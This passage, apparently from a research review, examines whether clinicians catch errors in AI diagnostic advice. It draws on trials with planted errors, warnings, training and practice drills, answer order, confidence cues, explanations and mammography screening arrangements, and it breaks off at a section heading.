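In the best-known trial in this area, mentioned earlier, errors in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians who had taken an AI course. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which NEJM AI published in 2026. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint, reports that all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

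Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references or both. Half received the recommendations unmodified, and half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor.

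Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, one for each correct finding for or against it, and up to one for each sensible next step. Their choice of the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and nine if it was a reasonable alternative, so this choice strongly influenced the total.

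| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Scores in the second row include half credit for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, so they are not exactly the share of correct diagnoses. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

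The averages understate how much lower scores were in the flawed cases, because the second group also received sound advice in three cases. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group must have scored about 62% on the flawed cases, 23 points lower than with sound advice, since the average of 84.9 and 61.7 is 73.3. The adjusted difference gives about 57% instead. The true score could be higher than both estimates if physicians who noticed an error also began to distrust the sound advice.

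NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT's advice. If its errors had no effect on the other 30%, those who consulted it lost about 33 points on the flawed cases.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have scored 62% on the flawed cases, or they might have scored 45%. The trial does show that physicians are still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training, which is a reason not to treat a training certificate as a safeguard.

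The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 23-point gap may come from physicians not getting correct advice, rather than from the errors misleading them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, suggests how large that part could be. It randomly assigned 60 AI-trained physicians to work with or without a language model, and 58 completed the study. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Correct advice therefore raised scores by almost 29 points, more than the whole gap in the later trial. The later trial's preprint attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the trial can't separate that from the lack of correct advice.

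In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad advice from a colleague has the same effect. The experiment described earlier supports them, since the same wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Qazi's trial could not test this because it attributed all the planted errors to ChatGPT. If the objection is right, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for the effect, and a course should teach doctors to weigh advice from any source.

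Even if a colleague's mistakes would get through just as often, the AI system's errors are no less harmful. A doctor who asks a colleague about an occasional difficult case can ask how sure the colleague is and why. An AI system can advise on every case, and it may give the same wrong advice to every doctor in a hospital. Hospitals also rely on the doctor to catch the system's mistakes, so it matters how often the doctor misses them.

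### Whether training helps doctors use good advice

The 29-point gain in the earlier Pakistani trial may not show that training worked, even though a similar trial without such a course found almost no gain. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 physicians by specialty rather than for AI training. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

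The comparison is weak because unaided physicians scored 42.6% in the Pakistan trial and 74% in the trial by Goh and colleagues, so a model had much more room to improve results in Pakistan, with or without a course. The trained physicians also left much of the model's ability unused, since the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than they did with it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, which puts it roughly 14 points above those who used it.

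Neither trial deliberately added errors to the AI output. If training makes physicians follow a model more readily, that would help them when the model is right but could hurt them when it is wrong.

### Warnings about error rates

A warning is much cheaper than a course, and researchers can randomly assign it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians and to classify images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Each of the first 60 images came with an AI label. The label was wrong on ten of them, always those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

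Before classifying any images, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. After the first 60 images, all three groups classified another 25 without the AI.

| Information about the AI | Errors on the wrongly labelled images | Errors on the same type of image later, without AI | Participants' estimate of the AI's error rate |
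|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Wrong labels influenced the students. The students made errors only 5% to 7% of the time on equally difficult images that the AI labelled correctly.

The difference between emphasising errors and emphasising accuracy was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish the paper's conclusion, stated in its abstract, that emphasising errors works better. The group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the wrongly labelled images. In an analysis that also accounted for which colour indicated disease, the differences between the three groups across all ten images narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The groups also did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. The study provides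 modest evidence that stating an error rate helps, but very little evidence about how to word it.

All three groups did about equally well on images with correct labels, so the warnings did not seem to produce more false overrides. But the task was easy enough that students could see for themselves when a label was right, which a doctor reading a faint shadow on an X-ray often can't do.

The last column of the table suggests why an error rate may be of limited use. The students who weren't given one estimated the AI's real error rate (16.7%) most accurately, but still followed its errors most often. An overall rate doesn't show a reviewer which outputs are wrong. It might have been more useful to tell the students that the AI made errors on samples with slightly more light cells than dark ones.

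Vicente and Matute ran two further experiments to test a general message that AI can make errors and be biased. In the first, with 198 participants, the message reduced the tendency to repeat the AI's bias once participants worked without it. The second, with 243 participants, included a group that never used AI. The message gave some protection, but warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than that group.

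Warnings may add little for medical students who are already cautious. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which students received diagnostic feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. Standard warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong did not meaningfully change their diagnostic behaviour. The students already moved toward the advice less than people usually do in such experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further warnings have little effect once a source's credibility has fallen below a certain level. This would explain the null result, but so would the simpler possibility that students ignored the warnings.

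Warnings on individual outputs could at least direct attention to particular cases. Qazi's group has since tested a broadly similar prompt with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Knowledge of medicine and knowledge of AI

Leroy and colleagues report that medical training significantly changed how clinicians responded to the autism software. They compared clinicians who had completed it with those who had not, and none of the participants had any formal education in AI.

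| Correct decisions | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training not completed | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The interaction between training and the software's correctness was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends on ten decisions in which the software's suggestion was wrong. Six of those ten concerned a child whose notes still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six participants reached the wrong decision anyway. The researchers recommend AI-literacy training for anyone who uses such software. Their results cannot support or contradict that advice, and fit at least as well with clinicians needing to know more about autism.

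Subject knowledge also seems to help in wound diagnosis. Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with certified training, and those with a physician's level of experience, agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations, though they still agreed with some. Unlike AI literacy, deep knowledge of a specialty takes years to acquire, so a hospital can't teach it in an afternoon before installing a new system.

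In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) showed final-year medical students at Imperial College London ten answers to examination questions by GPT-3.5, an older model. Five of the answers were wrong. On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, and 56% did so for a sound reason. Asked what had helped, students mostly named pathology teaching and interactive case-based sessions, but the study didn't test whether students who had received more of this teaching judged the answers better. Only 5% of those who answered a question about "clinical prompt engineering", the skill of writing good instructions for a model, knew what it was.

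Averaged across the individual questions, 71% of students recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognised a right answer as right, which gives a false override rate of about 43%. By the formula given earlier, reviewers like these would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than about 38% of the time, even if they corrected every error they caught.

The Chinese trainee general practitioners described earlier were far less suspicious than the London students, with a catch rate of 26% and a false override rate of 14%, but their threshold was similar, at about 35%. The London students' catch rate was almost three times as high, yet neither group would have been much use as reviewers of a reasonably good model. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions and different models, and up to 41% of the London students skipped a question. It still shows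 how a course could triple the catch rate without making its graduates more useful as reviewers.

The evidence that understanding AI helps clinicians catch its errors is mostly indirect. In *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, a national survey, students who said they understood AI better were more likely to say that they double-checked its answers. But careful students may be more likely both to understand AI and to check its answers, and students who check an answer may still miss its errors.

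### Practice on wrong outputs

Practice can teach people where a particular system fails and what its failures look like. The most informative experiment comes from industrial psychology and is reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the software could fail and that they should check it.

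The software worked perfectly during practice for half of the participants. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers told them after each 20-minute session how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the software handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults.

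The advantage disappeared at the next fault the automation missed, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practice group also overlooked. The warned participants had apparently learned as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from the practice sessions. In a hospital, that first failure could harm a patient, so it is better for clinicians to encounter it during training. Product training that shows only correct output would leave them without that experience, like the warned group.

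The benefit was also narrow. When the software gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from 2006, in which false diagnoses during practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for faults the software missed.

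These results are suggestive at best, because the analysis included only 23 participants, none of them clinicians. If they hold for AI scribes, doctors who practise finding invented sentences may get no better at noticing missing ones. A practice set would have to include both kinds of error, in roughly the forms that the hospital's own system produces.

Two years later, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded more pessimistically in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18% of the practice group still overlooked a missed fault. But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training never reduces errors.

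Proposals for giving clinicians this kind of practice are further along than trials of it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a hypothetical drill for doctors who use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails. The organisers would add a small but important mistake to some drafts and immediately tell any doctor who failed to report it. If many doctors failed, the organisers could arrange a course. They would also have to watch for doctors who became too sceptical afterwards. The paper uses email as its example because most enquiries are not urgent, so a short delay does little harm. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, suggest a classroom version in which medical students would take a basic course on AI, work through cases with it and then discuss the results with a teacher. The students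 in their study did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence, but the study did not test the proposed training.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive AI training or not, and then counted the wrong outputs they caught. No trial appears to have tested practice with planted errors among clinicians in the same way.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. Suppose untrained clinicians catch 50% of planted errors and a worthwhile course would raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs to make about 385 judgments of wrong outputs. If each clinician judges six, that takes about 65 clinicians per group, compared with 22 in Qazi's trial. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

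It is even less certain how long any benefit lasts. Participants in the spacecraft experiment were tested on the same day they practised, and the students in the warning experiments went straight from the message to the task. There is reason to expect the effect to fade, since in the small study of people overseeing AI agents described earlier, the alertness that followed an obvious failure had largely gone after one correct task. Waldock and colleagues mention a five-week introduction to medical AI in which attendance fell and students had trouble retaining the material.

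Pilots repeat their training because skills fade. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites a European requirement that pilots spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and proposes regular simulations in which clinicians learn when to trust and when to question AI. It also describes drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication, though hospitals often organise these ad hoc. Nobody yet knows how often clinicians would need refresher training on AI errors. A trial could find out by retesting the same clinicians after, say, six months, with new errors, and after a change of software.

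### What clinicians now receive

Most clinicians seem to have had no AI training. Alati, Pigné and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,625 French health professionals and students between December 2024 and March 2025 for *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*. Only 6.6% of those who answered the question had received AI-specific training, while 78.3% wanted some. The respondents came from an online professional community and may have been more interested in technology than their colleagues. Many more clinicians may also have taken a course since then.

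Alati and colleagues cite other surveys with similar figures. Among 165 young French paediatricians, 5% had received specific training and 87% considered it necessary. Among 939 healthcare students in Pakistan, 11.8% had received formal training. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of 115 studies, estimates that 19.6% of physicians and trainees have a high level of knowledge about AI and up to 36.3% have a low level. It adds that those who report knowing about AI mostly understand it in general terms rather than technically.

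There is no standard course. A 2024 review cited by Alati and colleagues found 30 educational programmes for medical students, residents and practising physicians, but only two curriculum frameworks. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws on human oversight don't settle what a course should contain, because they don't define the skills an overseer needs.

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop that replaced one journal club session for internal medicine residents between July and December 2025. The residents entered a fictional patient's case into a language model, compared the outputs in small groups and learned a method for appraising them. The share of respondents who felt confident about critically appraising AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards, and the share who worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. Because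 the surveys were anonymous and fewer residents answered the second one, some of the change may reflect who replied.

People with AI training were also more confident in the French survey. Greater confidence is a doubtful sign that a course on oversight worked, because doctors misled by false advice about eardrums felt as sure as before. More worry about errors may be a better sign, but a resident can worry about inaccurate output in general and still accept a wrong dose.

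## Trials of how the review step is arranged

A hospital can also change the review itself by deciding whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after forming their own, what the screen shows beside that answer, and which cases a second person reads. Randomised trials have tested several of these choices. Few of them measured separately how often clinicians caught wrong outputs and how often they overrode correct ones, so an improved score doesn't always mean better oversight.

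### Answering before or after the AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. One group of 27 saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered without the model, using ordinary references such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted their answer into the system, read the model's analysis and revised or kept their answer. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticisms of each.

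| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than physicians without AI, but neither did better than the AI alone. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the group that answered first, so a second look at the case may explain part of that group's gain.

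The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient. They took about ten and a half minutes per case. Those who answered first took about one minute longer, or one and a half minutes longer if the six participants who did not follow the instructions are left out.

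Among the physicians who answered before reading the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read it and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more errors.

The order also affected the model, which often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use for catching mistakes. Software could avoid this by running the model without the clinician's diagnoses and showing its answer only after the clinician has answered.

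The design of the software may matter more than the order. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the structured collaboration, but their participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

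Doctors may defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's suggestion from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

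The researchers also counted "deferential" physicians, those who were never right when the AI was wrong. When the suggestion came with a written explanation from a language model, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the suggestion first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first".

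The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The study divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to roughly four people. The measure is also poorly suited to such a hard task. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and most of them saw just two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI and saw two such photographs would have about a 78% chance of missing both, and would then count as deferential. The low baseline also weakens the study's more reassuring finding, that wrong suggestions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, because their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

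Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion also did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. None of the three experiments therefore shows that recording a judgment first makes the final decision more accurate. A likely reason is that people can still abandon a correct answer after recording it. Recorded answers would probably be more useful if disagreement with the AI led to further action. For example, Xu and colleagues suggest that the software could automatically request a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion substantially changes a clinician's assessment. Recorded answers would also give a hospital the baseline of unaided performance it needs for the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

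### Warnings on individual outputs

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi's group tested a warning that varied from case to case, unlike the general warnings described earlier. The 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

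The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, intended to give physicians a realistic idea of its reliability. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, accompanied by a traffic light, with red for low confidence. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. If the three models rated a recommendation at 20%, 30% and 70%, for example, the physician would see 40%.

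Physicians who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors in half of the cases lowered scores by 14 points. The 7.6-point gain suggests that the cues may have prevented around half of that drop, but the comparison is very rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The confidence interval also allows for a much smaller effect.

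The trial can't show which cue helped, because every physician in the treatment group received both. The traffic light could account for the whole effect. The accuracy figure could even have been counterproductive, since a good result on standard tests may make a system seem more reliable than it was in this trial, where half of its recommendations were wrong. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups, one with only the traffic light, one with only the accuracy figure, one with both and one with neither. This matters in practice because an accuracy figure is easy to display, whereas the traffic light requires three more models to assess every output.

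An average score across all six cases also doesn't show how often physicians followed the correct recommendations. Green lights may have encouraged physicians to follow them, or mistaken red lights may have led physicians to override some of them.

The signal can be wrong in either direction, but a green light on a wrong output is particularly dangerous because it looks to the physician like independent confirmation. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so three models may miss the same error as the one they are checking. Planted errors don't test this properly because researchers choose them, and the other models have no particular reason to share them. The signal may therefore work better in an experiment than on ChatGPT's own mistakes. Averaging can also hide a useful warning. If two models rate an output at 90% and the third at 15%, the physician sees a reassuring 65%, even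 though the third model may have found the error.

False red lights become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose a simplified, two-colour signal turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. When half of the outputs are wrong, as in the trial, about nine in ten red lights are justified. When 5% are wrong, 1,000 outputs produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false ones. About seven in ten red lights would then be false, and physicians might start to ignore them. The signal would still be informative, since only about 1% of green-lit outputs would be wrong.

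### Showing the model's reasoning

Clinicians might notice where an AI system went wrong if they could see how it reached its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats.

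| Format | Gain over the group without AI | Model's main diagnosis correct | Wrong main diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 13 of 20 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning that ends in one diagnosis | 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) | 16 of 20 | 30% |

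The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than every other group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's errors.

The last column only partly supports this conclusion. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses when they saw reasoning than when they saw a list, but about as many as when they saw little or no explanation. The reasoning therefore did not noticeably help them catch errors, and the clearest result is that the list did harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses.

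The model's step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct answers more convincing. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% to 94% of the time if they saw this reasoning and 81% to 90% of the time if they saw little or no explanation.

The format changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation, because GPT-4 gave different answers under different instructions, so the radiologists who saw reasoning received correct advice more often. The cases with wrong advice also differed between the groups, and the reasoning group had only four. In an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured it. A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

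Other experiments have found little or no benefit from explanations. The heatmaps tested by Jabbour and colleagues did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians were no more accurate with written explanations than with only the AI's suggestion and confidence level, though their own confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations.

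Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners in China explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect their accuracy in diagnosing lung conditions, but they trusted highlighted text the most and took the longest to use flowcharts.

Several differences could explain why the results conflict:

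- **The source of the explanation.** Spitzer and colleagues had the model reason its way to a diagnosis, so a flaw in the reasoning could reveal a flaw in the answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier chose the diagnosis and a separate language model then wrote a justification for it, even when it was wrong. A mole with an irregular shape could thus receive a plausible argument for melanoma.
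- **The reader's knowledge.** The radiologists were working in their own specialty and could compare the reasoning with what they knew. The primary care physicians rarely recognised the skin conditions without help, so they had less to compare it with.
- **The type of explanation.** A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but doesn't explain why that evidence points to pneumonia.
- **The difficulty of the task.** In the study by Chu and colleagues, the doctors chose from three possible answers and were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, which left little room for improvement. Every participant also received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

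Better explanations also take longer to read. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words per case, compared with 63 for the version with little or no explanation. That length is manageable for a difficult scan, but a doctor approving dozens of routine outputs would probably start skimming.

### Separating the interview from the approval

An AI system can also do the first part of a consultation and leave the medical decision to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with a version of Google's AMIE. The system interviews a patient by text but is instructed not to give individual medical advice. A separate AI component checks each message for such advice and rewrites the message if necessary before it is sent. After the interview, the system drafts a message to the patient and a clinical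 note with possible diagnoses and a plan.

A primary care physician later reviews the drafts alongside the full transcript. The physician can edit them and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nobody has to watch the interview live, unlike in the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI, to one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as the AI and write the same documents. More experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Independent physicians rated the results.

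| | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Scenarios in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |

The AI did best on diagnosis and overall quality, but the comparison favours it because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

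The last row of the table matters most for oversight. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in four of the AI's 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. These results fit the theory described earlier, since the AI's drafts were better than the human ones.

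The independent physicians judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the AI's scenarios, though this was more often than for either human group. They usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Too little information was the problem in only 7% of the AI's scenarios. But the system asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. A reviewer can't tell from the transcript what the patient would have said about the rest, and has to request a follow-up to find out.

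Reviewing the AI's drafts took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study, not from a group in the same trial. Reviewers took slightly longer on the AI's drafts than on the human ones, probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

### Choosing which cases need a second reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

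In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists in this group could also use the software's findings as they read. About 90% of mammograms went to only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

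The trial removed the second radiologist's reading for about 90% of women and kept it only for the mammograms with the highest risk. This would reduce the readings needed for 100 mammograms from 200 to 110, or by 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an actual reduction of 44.2%.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
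| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the most important test of the new arrangement because they include cancers that a second reader might have caught. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the additional cancers found at screening.

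MASAI is much stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases because it measured what happened to real patients over two years. But it compares two complete arrangements, so it can't show how often radiologists caught the software's errors. Those errors matter most when a cancer receives a low score and only one radiologist reads the mammogram. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of the other 12.9%. The eye-tracking study described earlier suggests that this radiologist may search less carefully when the software marks nothing. MASAI's overall results are reassuring, but a gain among high-risk mammograms could hide some loss among the rest.

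In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The trial found that one radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the radiologist's first reading, and it sends disagreements to a discussion instead of leaving one person to decide whether to trust the software.

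### The design choices compared

| Design choice | Effect on wrong outputs | Effect on correct outputs | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's output | No proven gain; in the heart-sound experiment, 52% caught instead of 65%, which may be chance | Unclear; overall accuracy was similar in either order | About 1 to 1.5 extra minutes per written case |
| Accuracy figure plus a traffic light | Probably helpful; overall scores rose 7.6 points when half of the cases contained errors | Unknown; false red lights could cause false overrides | Little extra reading, but three more models must assess each output |
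| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare answer | Little difference; radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses either way | Radiologists followed 91% to 94% instead of 81% to 90% | About 190 words to read instead of 63 |
| List of five diagnoses instead of a bare answer | Harmful; radiologists followed 63% to 80% of wrong main diagnoses | Radiologists followed 75% to 88% instead of 81% to 90% | About 210 words to read instead of 63 |
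| AI interviews the patient, physician approves the drafts | Edits improved the diagnoses in 7% of scenarios | Edits made the diagnoses worse in 22% of scenarios | About 40% less physician time than a full text consultation |
| Second radiologist only for the highest-risk mammograms | No sign of more missed cancers | Specificity unchanged at 98.5% | 44% less reading |

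## What happens when clinicians review AI in real care

Few field studies can report the true share of AI errors that clinicians catch, because in a working clinic, unlike in most experiments, often nobody can say which outputs are wrong. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis treats the patient for it and enters it in the record, which then matches the AI's output. The patient may get better anyway, or may go to another clinic when the treatment fails. A doctor who rejects an output seldom writes down why, and may have spotted an error, distrusted the software or never read the output.

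A hospital that receives fewer reports from staff can't assume that errors have become rarer. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its record system. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. These users sent in less feedback than the pilot group had, and Yuksel concludes that people report less once a tool becomes routine.

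### How expert review supplies an estimate

Researchers can estimate how often clinicians catch AI errors if they have the clinician's notes from before the AI's output, the output itself and the final notes. Experts read all three, decide which outputs were wrong, and check whether the errors appear in the final notes.

This method has weaknesses that studies with planted errors avoid. Reviewers know only what the clinician wrote down, and can't examine the patient. They may overlook the same plausible errors that clinicians overlook, which makes the catch rate look better than it is. They may also mistake sound advice for errors, which matters a lot when real errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly labelled 3% of 1,400 safe outputs as harmful, they would add 42 false cases, and every clinician who sensibly followed that advice would count as having missed an error.

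The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool, AI Consult, to its electronic record system. It sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and displays the model's advice. The officer writes first, so the AI checks the officer's work and the officer then has to judge the AI's comments. Researchers can therefore see what the officer planned before receiving any advice.

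### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 records

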